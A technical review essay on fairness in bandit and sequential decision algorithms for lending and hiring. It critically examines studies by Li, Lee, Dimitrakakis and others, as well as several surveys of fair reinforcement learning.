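*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives a regret bound that depends on the size of the smaller group. The arms are classifiers or human experts, and an arm's value is its accuracy minus its price and a penalty for the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. The algorithm is Thompson sampling with a separate probability distribution for each group's rate. The part of the bound that comes from fairness is roughly proportional to 1/√π, where π is the smaller group's share of the cases. When that share is 2 per cent instead of 50, this part is about five times as large, and it takes about 25 times as many rounds to bring the average regret down to the same level. The algorithm needs about the same number of people from the smaller group in both cases, but they arrive less often when the group is small.

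In that result, the algorithm eventually sees the true outcome whatever the classifier predicted, so there is no selective feedback. To see outcomes for the small group, a bank would have to wait for its members to apply and also accept them.

Another approach builds the uncertainty into the measure of fairness. Suppose a bank considers two models of its applicants equally likely. Under one, its lending rule favours women by 20 percentage points, and under the other it favours men by 20 points. The average of the two models shows no gap, so the rule looks fair although it is unfair under both. In *Bayesian fairness* (2017), Dimitrakakis and colleagues instead calculate the unfairness under each model and average the results.

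Dimitrakakis and colleagues compared a Bayesian rule with a rule based on the average model, using COMPAS, a set of records of US criminal defendants. The decision-maker saw a person's outcome and group only after choosing one of the two available actions. The Bayesian rule held up, while the other rule's performance got worse. The researchers presume that the difference comes from taking uncertainty into account, but this test used a single dataset and did not isolate the cause.

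Universities, too, see grades only for the students they admit. In *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty*, Yiepnou and Dimitrakakis (2025) update a model of students' results after each year's intake and use it to choose the next year's admission probabilities. Their objective sums the logarithm of each course's total grades, so a strong student adds most in a course where the rest of the cohort is weak. On a simulator built from real admissions data, policies that adapted each year did substantially better than fixed ones, especially when admitting a student was expensive. The policies maximise only this objective, and fairness is measured afterwards.

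### The hiring study in detail

In the hiring study by Li and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2026), UCB and supervised learning both chose better candidates than the recruiters did, but UCB raised the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees while supervised learning lowered it.

The two algorithms start from the same model, trained on the 2,617 people whom the firm interviewed in 2016 and 2017. It predicts an applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed. UCB's bonus is 1.96 times a measure of how unusual the applicant is compared with the training data. The measure covers every feature, so an uncommon degree raises the score, just as an uncommon ethnicity does. On average, Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses than others. But the firm interviewed so few applicants that small differences in score could decide who got an interview.

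Li and colleagues then ran both algorithms on 39,947 later applications, in batches of 100. Each algorithm could learn only from the applicants it chose whom the firm had also interviewed. In their example, UCB picks 50 theatre graduates, of whom recruiters had interviewed only five. If those five are typical, the algorithm learns accurately but slowly. If recruiters had picked the five best, it overestimates theatre graduates and keeps choosing too many.

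Three checks address this problem, and they are not equally convincing.

- The first uses only people whom the firm interviewed. When UCB and a model of the recruiters' preferences disagreed about who belonged in the top half, the firm had hired 17 per cent of UCB's choices and 6 per cent of the recruiters'. This says nothing about the people whom recruiters rejected.
- The second is the estimate from similar applicants that produced the hiring rates given earlier, which assumes that recruiters saw nothing important that the data omit. In support of that assumption, the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the strict recruiters' interviewees did no better than the lenient ones'.
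- The third looks at applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Among them, the firm hired 8.5 per cent of those with high UCB scores and 6.3 per cent of those with low ones. The standard errors are 2.6 and 1.2 points, so this difference could easily be chance, and so could the larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants among the high scorers (9.8 against 6.9 per cent). The corresponding result for supervised learning is clear: they made up 4.5 per cent of its high scorers and 13.9 per cent of its low ones.

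The evidence is therefore strong that supervised learning would have narrowed the firm's intake, but weaker that exploration itself improved the firm's choices. Li and colleagues found no sign that either algorithm learned during the 16 months, and the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees under UCB did not fall. The estimated quality of supervised learning's choices seemed to decline until it matched UCB's, but the estimates are noisy. UCB learned more effectively only in simulations, where Li and colleagues changed the quality of applicants over time. They add that gains from the exploration bonus would not last if the candidates it favoured turned out to be weaker.

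The study also compares UCB with a quota that made supervised learning choose interviewees in proportion to each group's share of applicants. About 10 per cent of the quota's interviewees would have been hired, no better than under the recruiters. Li and colleagues blame the rigid timing, because the quota applied to every batch of 100 and the algorithm had to pick someone from a group even when the batch contained no strong candidate from it. But the quota moved only about 14 per cent of interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants. Even if the firm had hired none of them, supervised learning's hiring rate should have fallen only from 32 per cent to about 27. Most of the drop must come from applying the quota to every group in every small batch, or from noise in the estimate. The result is therefore poor evidence against quotas that run over a longer period.

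All these figures measure success by whether the firm offered the person a job and the person accepted, so biased interviewers would affect the algorithms too. Performance ratings could provide a check, but only 180 of the people hired had both a score and a rating.

### Six kinds of uncertainty

Dan has a wide interval because there are few past loans to people like him, but a lender can be uncertain for other reasons. Lee and colleagues distinguish six kinds of uncertainty so that auditors can look for the source of a disparity and choose a remedy that fits it.

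| Kind | What the bank doesn't know | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Desired state | which existing inequalities it ought to correct | discussion with those affected |
| Representation | how far its data differ from the population | more data, or reweighting |
| Measurement | whether its records measure what it cares about | better records |
| Model | whether another model would decide better | exploration near the cutoff |
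| Prediction | how far off one applicant's estimate may be | intervals, and exploration where they are wide |
| Feedback | what refused applicants would have done | lending to some of them |

The first four kinds affect the whole system, and the last two affect particular people or groups. Lee and colleagues accept that the kinds interact. Dan's case involves representation, because the bank has made few loans to people like him, then prediction, because the interval is wide, and then feedback, because a refusal keeps it wide. Distinguishing the kinds still matters for the remedy, because a bank cannot learn from exploration which inequalities it ought to correct.

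### Five ways to lend

To show how the last three kinds produce disparities, Lee and colleagues simulated 20,000 loan applicants in two groups and added various biases. For example, the records might understate one group's income or count some of its repaid loans as defaults. The bank knows every outcome in the first quarter, trains a logistic regression on them, and updates it each quarter with the results of the loans it makes. Its budget covers 80 per cent of the applicants who would truly repay. They compared five methods:

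- **No exploration** lends to those with the highest predicted chance of repaying.
- **Naive exploration** also lends to a few randomly chosen people whose predictions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.
- **Probability-weighted exploration** chooses those few with a preference for people who are likelier to repay.
- **Uncertainty-aware exploration** chooses them at random from those whose confidence interval contains the cutoff.
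- **Counterfactual utility** makes no separate exploratory loans. It trains the model on an objective that also gives a value to each refused applicant.

None of these methods sets Dan's chance equal to the probability that Dan is a better risk than Clara. The uncertainty-aware method comes closest, but Dan's chance would not depend on that probability.

Because the data are simulated, Lee and colleagues know the true outcome for everyone, including people the bank refused, whose outcomes a real lender would not see. They measured the gaps between groups in selection rates and error rates against these outcomes.

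When the bias was in the recorded repayments, the counterfactual method greatly reduced the gap in selection rates, and the other four methods performed similarly to one another. When the bias was in the recorded income, the counterfactual method did worst of the five, and its gap grew over time. When the error in the income record also depended on the group, every method left a large gap. Across all settings combined, the uncertainty-aware and probability-weighted methods had smaller and steadier gaps in selection rates than no exploration.

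According to the main text, the counterfactual method reduces bias without lowering profit. In the appendix, which covers more settings, it is consistently the least profitable method, and probability-weighted exploration is the most profitable in nearly every condition. The profits in the main comparison all lie between 6 and 7 on a normalised scale, so the best and worst methods differ by about a seventh at most. A large gain in fairness may be worth a small loss of profit, but the main text reports no loss.

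Some details of the simulation are inconsistent. The text describes ten quarters, but the list of settings gives eight rounds. More seriously, the equations apply the biases to the group coded 1, which the text calls the advantaged majority. If the equations are right, the simulated bias falls on the group the method is not meant to protect.

### What the counterfactual method optimised

Lee and colleagues give two formulas for a refused applicant that have opposite signs, and both appear in the conference version of the paper. Under the first, in their definition of the bank's true utility, the bank gains when it refuses somebody who would default and loses when it refuses somebody who would repay. Under the second, in the training objective, the bank gains the profit it would expect from the refused loan. The table applies both formulas to the earlier loan, with a gain of $40 and a loss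 of $60.

| Chance of repaying | Lend | Refuse, by the first formula | Refuse, by the training formula | Refuse, on the bank's books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −$40 | +$20 | −$40 | $0 |
| 0.55 | −$5 | −$15 | −$5 | $0 |
| 0.90 | +$30 | −$50 | +$30 | $0 |

Under the first formula, the bank lends to anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, regardless of the size of the gain and the loss. In the second row, this leads to a loan that loses money on average.

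By their own description of the training, the method optimised the second formula. For each applicant, the objective is

(g + l) × (p + D × (Y − p)) − l

where g is the gain, l the loss, p the predicted chance of repaying, Y the outcome (1 or 0) and D the decision, a number between 0 and 1. If the predictions are accurate, Y equals p on average and the term with D vanishes. Lending and refusing then have the same value, as the table shows, so the objective gives the bank no reason to choose one applicant over another.

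Only p remains. The method can raise its score by predicting that the people it refuses would repay, whether or not they would. Because the budget is fixed, this tends to move refused applicants up the ranking and make good and bad risks harder to tell apart. It would help whichever group the bank refuses more often and lower profit. That fits the low profits and the smaller gaps when recorded repayments were biased, but it does not explain why the method did worst when recorded income was biased. Lee and colleagues credit the improvement to counting missed opportunities, but overestimating repayment for everyone refused could produce much of it. Rerunning the method with the correct value of a refusal would show which explanation is right.

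### Lotteries, bonuses and the law

Exploration raises legal problems in credit and employment, where each decision can matter a great deal to the applicant. Lee and colleagues point out that an exploring algorithm may refuse a loan to someone it expects to repay. It may also give different answers to two people with identical files, which could breach European non-discrimination law if a court accepts one of them as a proper comparison for the other. US law has traditionally examined which inputs a model uses, which gives little guidance on a system whose answer to the same inputs can change. Even if exploration leads to a better policy for a group in the long run, that may not be a defence when someone the bank refused in the meantime brings a claim.

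Exploring policies can also take a long time to outperform a deterministic one. Lee and colleagues note that in the experiments of Kilbertus and colleagues, this happened only at the fiftieth step, which would be more than twelve years if each step lasted three months.

One reply is that hiring already involves a lottery. At the firm that Li and colleagues studied, applicants got a recruiter at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. Two people with the same résumé therefore had different chances, though nobody had designed the difference or could easily see it. A deliberate lottery is easier to audit, but that also makes it easier to challenge in court. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that people's judgement of a random procedure depends partly on how familiar it is, so people may accept being assigned a strict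 or lenient recruiter by chance but object to a computer's random draw.

Another reply is to use exploration only to add chances. A semi-logistic policy approves everyone the model expects to be profitable and some of the others at random, so the randomness can only help people the bank would otherwise have turned down. This works if the bank can lend to everyone who qualifies. With a fixed budget or a single job, choosing one person in order to explore means turning down another.

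UCB needs no lottery, since applicants with identical files who apply at the same time get the same score. But the bonus may depend on race. Li and colleagues found that Asian applicants got smaller bonuses partly because they made up 58 per cent of the pool. US regulators call it *disparate treatment* when an employer treats applicants differently because of their demographics, and Europe's Equal Treatment Directive similarly prohibits direct discrimination. Lee and colleagues argue that responding to uncertainty differs from affirmative action because it does not favour a group as such. That defence is hard to sustain when the algorithm uses group membership to calculate uncertainty.

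Li and colleagues therefore ran UCB without race, ethnicity or gender. The Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell from 24 to 14 per cent, which was above the share among recruiters' picks and close to the groups' share of applicants. The Asian share of interviewees rose from 43 to 63 per cent, and the white share fell from 33 to 23 per cent. The hiring rate dropped only slightly. The blinded version could still use features correlated with race, such as the region where someone studied, so it avoids explicit differences in treatment but can still produce unequal results.

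A loan made partly to gather information can harm the person who receives it. If Dan defaults, the bank loses $60 but gains a useful record, while Dan is left with a debt and a damaged credit history. An interview that ends in rejection harms a candidate much less, so an uncertainty bonus is easier to justify for interviews than for loans.

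## What the surveys cover and what they say is missing

Lee and colleagues classified the kinds of uncertainty because they thought earlier work had dealt with them one at a time. Six surveys published between 2020 and 2024 contain other criticisms of research on fair learning.

*Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) mainly covers classifiers that classify each person once. *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms* (Zhang and Liu, 2020) covers decisions made one after another. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) compares research on fairness with research on machines, such as robots, that plan their actions under ethical rules. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) covers what happens to fairness over time. Surveys by Gajane and colleagues and by Reuel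 and Ma cover reinforcement learning, the wider family of trial-and-error methods that includes bandits.

| Survey | Scope | Treatment of bandits | Sorting of fairness notions | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caton and Haas | Machine learning, mostly yes-or-no classification | One passage | By the statistic compared, such as selection or error rates | No guideline for choosing a measure; neglect of proxies for protected traits |
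| Zhang and Liu | Sequential decisions | A full section, with definitions and regret bounds | Individual or group | Long-term effects of fairness rules on the population |
| Gajane and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, theory and applications | 15 of the 17 results in the main theory table | Individual, group, minimum share, other | Societal bias; individual against group fairness; explainability; few lower bounds; poor early performance |
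| Nashed and colleagues | Classifiers and planning systems | One paragraph | Equal errors, or obedience to moral rules | Audits; evidence on harm from systems in use |
| Reuel and Ma | Reinforcement learning with one or several agents | Short passages on definitions and algorithms | Eight families of definitions | Choice of definition; fairness over time; attacks; human feedback |
| Gohar and colleagues | Long-term fairness | Meritocratic rules and a few algorithms | Effort, cumulative group fairness, merit, causal | Short term against long term; real-world dynamics; overlapping groups; language models |

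### How reliable the surveys are on bandits

Reuel and Ma wrongly state that Zhang and Liu surveyed sequential decisions "without considering bandit settings". Zhang and Liu's survey has a section called "Bandits, Regret, and Fair Regret", which defines the bandit problem, explains the chained confidence intervals of Joseph and colleagues, and covers smooth fairness, learning from complaints and minimum shares. Gajane and colleagues, whose survey Reuel and Ma also discuss, had already noted that this section overlaps with their own work.

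Zhang and Liu exaggerate how much fairness increases regret. They compare the chaining algorithm's worst-case regret, of order √(K³T) for K arms, with a bound of K ln T / Δ for UCB, where Δ is the gap between the best arm and a worse one. The comparison is uneven because the UCB bound applies to problems with a known gap. The worst-case regret without fairness is about √(KT).

Other surveys misstate the meritocratic rule itself. Nashed and colleagues say it ensures that a better arm is always favoured over a worse one, but it only forbids favouring the worse arm. Gajane and colleagues write that a fair algorithm should not select an arm over one with a higher expected reward. Read literally, that would rule out the random draws that the chaining algorithm depends on. Gohar and colleagues describe the minimum-share rule of Patil and colleagues correctly in their text, but their table calls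 it "return parity", their term for equal long-term reward between groups.

The table of regret bounds that Gajane and colleagues compiled needs similar care, because 13 of its 17 rows give "cumulative regret" and no row includes a benchmark. Patil and colleagues measured their √(T ln T) regret for quotas against the best policy that meets the quotas, so it leaves out the reward that the quotas give up. Comparing it with the √(K³T) listed for meritocratic fairness therefore doesn't show that quotas lose much less reward.

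### No method for choosing a definition

Reuel and Ma find that fairness definitions are highly inconsistent and that the choice among them is often arbitrary. They attribute this to researchers designing a definition for one application or importing one from economics or computer networking. Four years earlier, Caton and Haas made the same complaint about classification, finding no clear guideline on which measures are best.

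The complaint is justified, because pool C would get anywhere from none to 55 per cent of the interviews depending on the rule. Reuel and Ma suggest looking for either a more general definition or a structured way to choose. The first option looks unpromising, since they doubt that researchers will ever agree on one. The existing definitions also protect different parties, so one cannot simply replace another.

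Partial methods exist for choosing a fairness rule. Gajane and colleagues would first ask whether the benefit is a basic human right. For rights such as affordable housing, essential health care and basic education, they favour rules that actively remove disparities and provide for everyone. For benefits that depend on unevenly distributed qualifications, they would accept weaker rules, along with separate efforts to spread the qualifications. They also want designers to consult social-science surveys on discrimination in the relevant area.

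Another way to choose a fairness rule is to agree on conditions and derive the rule from them, as Baek and Farias did in 2021 when they used Nash bargaining to divide the burden of exploration. Reuel and Ma do not cite their paper. Choosing the conditions still requires judgement, but people can debate whether a group should ever lose by sharing its data more easily than the slope of a merit function.

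### Fairness at every moment

Reuel and Ma write that researchers have often treated fairness as a goal for the final time step, and call for guarantees that hold throughout. In bandit research, this gap was never as wide as they suggest. The fairness rule that Joseph and colleagues proposed in 2016 must hold in every round. *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (2017) defines fairness both for a single round and for all rounds at once, in a model where a principal pays short-sighted agents to choose fairly. Patil and colleagues' quotas also hold at every moment. Even in reinforcement learning proper, the 2017 rule of Jabbari and colleagues, which Reuel and Ma describe, applies to each action. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) studies step-by-step constraints for groups.

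Lee and colleagues repeat the complaint and say their own work accounts for fairness in each time step. But their lending methods impose no fairness constraint in any quarter and only measure the gaps between groups over time.

Gohar and colleagues put first on their list the harder question of what to do when fairness now conflicts with fairness later. Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score by 10 points and a default lowers it by 20. A loan then raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If a rule requiring equal selection rates made the bank lend to people in one group who had a 50 per cent chance of repaying, they would lose 5 points on average, and the group would look less creditworthy at the next application.

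Gohar and colleagues report a 2018 finding by Lydia Liu and colleagues that, in a model of lending, equal selection rates and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. In *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Wen, Bastani and Topcu therefore model these effects as changes of state and define versions of the two criteria for that model. A bandit algorithm that meets its constraint in every round does not protect against decline, because the standard bandit model does not represent how a loan affects the borrower.

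### Gaps that later work has narrowed

Reuel and Ma asked in 2024 for learning methods that stay fair under attack. Zhang and Wang's 2026 results on corrupted rewards partly meet this need, but they cover only one fairness rule and problems where the state doesn't change, and the algorithm must know the attacker's budget in advance. Reuel and Ma also asked for methods that identify attacks, which remains difficult because the most troubling attack leaves total reward unchanged.

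In 2022 Gajane and colleagues complained that hardly any papers prove lower bounds, which are needed to tell whether an algorithm performs badly because of its design or because of the fairness constraint itself. Researchers have since proved such bounds for similarity fairness, for sharing rounds by merit when only a group's total is visible, for Nash welfare among several agents and for the p-mean. Gajane and colleagues also wrote that theorists had mostly neglected the trade-off between fairness and performance. That was already an overstatement, since the 2016 paper by Joseph and colleagues is largely about that trade-off.

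Reuel and Ma, by contrast, overstate the tradeoff when they write that any fair solution will reduce performance. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable recorded reward, but it does not always lower that reward, as with the quota for career changers in the engineering and sales example.

### Societal bias

Gajane and colleagues argue that bias is especially hard to correct in reinforcement learning, because the algorithm learns from its own experience without an informed supervisor. They think algorithms should offset disadvantages that people did not choose, but note that these are hard to identify. For example, birthplace, race and caste affect how much education people get, even though education can look like a choice.

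Schumann and colleagues object to fairness rules that only balance the statistics of the data, because such rules miss the chance to find out why the data are biased. Their algorithm can show which members of a disadvantaged group have recorded rewards that fall furthest short, but it assumes that the shortfall is bias. The need for outside evidence to test that assumption supports the case that Gajane and colleagues make for surveys of discrimination.

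There is also little evidence from real use. Gajane and colleagues list the hiring study by Li and colleagues among methods "deployed in the real-world", but Li and colleagues replayed past applications and the firm never used the algorithm. Nashed and colleagues know of no rigorous research on the harm done by sequential decision systems in operation, including who is harmed. They point out that an outside auditor would need the whole system, since a policy's mistakes appear only when it meets real situations. The small experiments with Tetris and quiz players are among the few tests of bandits on people, and neither involved a job or a loan.

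### Individuals, groups and human feedback

Gajane and colleagues collect objections to both group and individual fairness. Parity by race and parity by sex can both hold while black women do badly, and checking every combination of traits becomes impractical and prone to overfitting. They cite the philosopher Will Fleisher's objections to individual fairness. He argues that treating people similarly is not enough for fairness and that deciding which traits count requires a moral judgement. He also argues that whoever judges similarity may be biased, and that some values cannot be combined into a single measure of distance between people.

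Bandit work only partly answers these objections. Bechavod and colleagues' method needs no distance formula because an auditor reports unfair pairs, which weakens the objection about combining values but doesn't address auditor bias. Gajane and colleagues also cite work arguing that the conflict between the two ideals comes from applying the measures bluntly. Grazzi and colleagues' ranking within groups partly supports this argument, since it reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

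Similar disputes arise in training language models on human feedback. Developers ask people to compare answers, train a *reward model* to predict their preferences, and then train the language model to score well on it. If 60 per cent of people prefer one style of answer and 40 per cent another, a single reward model favours the majority's style, and the language model may learn to use it with everybody. In 2024, Reuel and Ma divided the problem into who gives the feedback, how to combine conflicting preferences, and whether the resulting model serves a fairness goal, and called all three understudied. One method they describe, MaxMin-RLHF, learns several reward models and maximises the satisfaction of the worst-served group, though its developers had tested it only on synthetic preferences.

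Combining preferences closely resembles making a bandit decision that several agents share. Both require choosing whether to maximize total reward, Nash welfare or the reward of the worst-off agent. Bandit algorithms record which agent gave which reward, but anonymous comparisons do not show who belongs to the minority, or even that there is one. Gohar and colleagues add that users steer the answers over many turns of a conversation, so a test of single answers would miss unfairness that builds up.

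### Do fairness measures ignore spread?

One of Lee and colleagues' two criticisms about uncertainty is that fairness measures compare groups only by their averages and ignore differences in spread. Their example is equality of opportunity, which requires the average decision to be the same across groups for people who would repay a loan.

The criticism that equal averages can hide different distributions does not apply to yes-or-no decisions, because the average determines the distribution of such decisions. If half the good applicants in each group get a loan, the decisions have the same distribution in both groups. The criticism does apply to scores, loan sizes and the probabilities that a policy assigns. Suppose every good applicant in one district has a 50 per cent chance of a loan, while in another district half are certain to get one and half are certain to be refused. This satisfies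 equality of opportunity, but similar people have similar prospects only in the first district.

Lee and colleagues worry mainly about lenders who prefer the applicants they know more about. Clara and Dan both have an estimated 65 per cent chance of repaying, but the bank knows more about Clara. A comparison of average predictions shows no disparity, yet a cautious bank lends only to people like Clara. Comparing selection rates would reveal the problem. Checking equality of opportunity would too, but that requires knowing which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

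Spread can come from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is chance, as in a coin toss, or from *epistemic* uncertainty, which is ignorance. More data reduces only the epistemic kind. Bandit rules respond to spread, but each responds to at most one kind.

| Rule | Response to chance | Response to ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share | none | none |
| Fairness of exposure | none | none in the ideal shares |
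| Meritocratic fairness | none | equal probabilities until the intervals separate |
| Thompson sampling | none | more tries for arms that might still be the best |
| Calibrated fairness | shares depend on how often each arm would win | none in the ideal shares |

The last row reflects a contrast Zhang and Liu draw between rules that compare expected rewards and the 2017 work of Liu and colleagues, which compares whole reward distributions. The criticism that fairness measures look only at averages therefore does not apply to the whole field.

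### Do researchers treat uncertainties one at a time?

The other criticism is that researchers fix specific biases without addressing how uncertainties interact. This is too strong for pairs of problems, since Bechavod and colleagues address unseen outcomes together with error rates estimated from limited data, and Li and colleagues address unseen outcomes together with unequal data on different groups. Work that combines three or more problems is rare. Lee and colleagues do little to fill this gap themselves. Each of their five lending methods is designed to isolate one mechanism, and one of their main tests raises a single bias while holding the others at zero.

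An example shows why interactions matter. Suppose people like Dan repay 65 per cent of the time, but the bank wrongly records one in ten of their repaid loans as a default. The repayment rate in its records will settle at 58.5 per cent, just below the 60 per cent at which it breaks even. More lending usually reduces a bank's ignorance, but here it makes the bank more confident in the wrong rate. After about 220 loans, the 95 per cent interval typically no longer contains the true rate. An optimistic bank, which lends as long as the upper end of the interval is above 60 per cent, stops after about 4,100 loans and then sees no further outcomes that could make it check its records. A cautious bank would have refused these applicants from the start, so both banks end up excluding them.

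### What bandit theory provides and what it assumes

Bandit theory precisely describes one kind of uncertainty, not knowing an arm's mean reward, but it relies on four assumptions that often fail in lending and hiring.

The theory takes the recorded reward to be the one that matters, which was not true of the miscoded loans.

It also assumes that a later try can replace an outcome nobody saw. A firm that skips pool B today can learn just as much by interviewing someone from B tomorrow. But a bank that refuses a borrower can replace the missing outcome only if it later accepts people who resemble that borrower in every way that affects repayment. Lee and colleagues find this kind of uncertainty hard to classify because it comes from ignorance, yet no amount of data reveals what a particular refused person would have done.

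The theory accounts for unequal data by using wider intervals for groups with fewer loans. But these intervals are valid only if the past cases are a fair sample. A bandit algorithm that starts with no data collects its own sample, while a bank inherits records of people its loan officers picked. If they approved only the 20 most promising people like Dan, the interval of 44 to 86 per cent is centred on the wrong number.

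Finally, the standard theory assumes a fixed population. Zhang and Liu describe how an algorithm can change the population. For example, voice assistants work better for native speakers, so other users may stop using them, which leaves even less data on their speech and makes the next version worse for them. In the survey by Gohar and colleagues, every bandit method in the main comparison is in the class where decisions don't change the environment.

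Some bandit models allow rewards to drift for outside reasons, such as changing tastes. *A Regret bound for Non-stationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints* (2020) studies fairness in this setting, where one possible assumption is a limit on how much the mean rewards can change each round. Under drift, the meritocratic rule loses much more reward, because old data go out of date. Suppose each pool's mean may move by 0.0001 a day, or one percentage point in a hundred days, and the firm can interview from every pool daily. If it averages the last n interviews from a pool, the margin of a 99 per cent interval is about 1.63/√n for chance plus 0.00005 × n for drift. This total is smallest at about 640 interviews, where it is 0.096. The intervals for A and B, centred on 0.8 and 0.7, therefore always overlap, and a firm that follows the rule must choose between those two pools at random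 for as long as it recruits.
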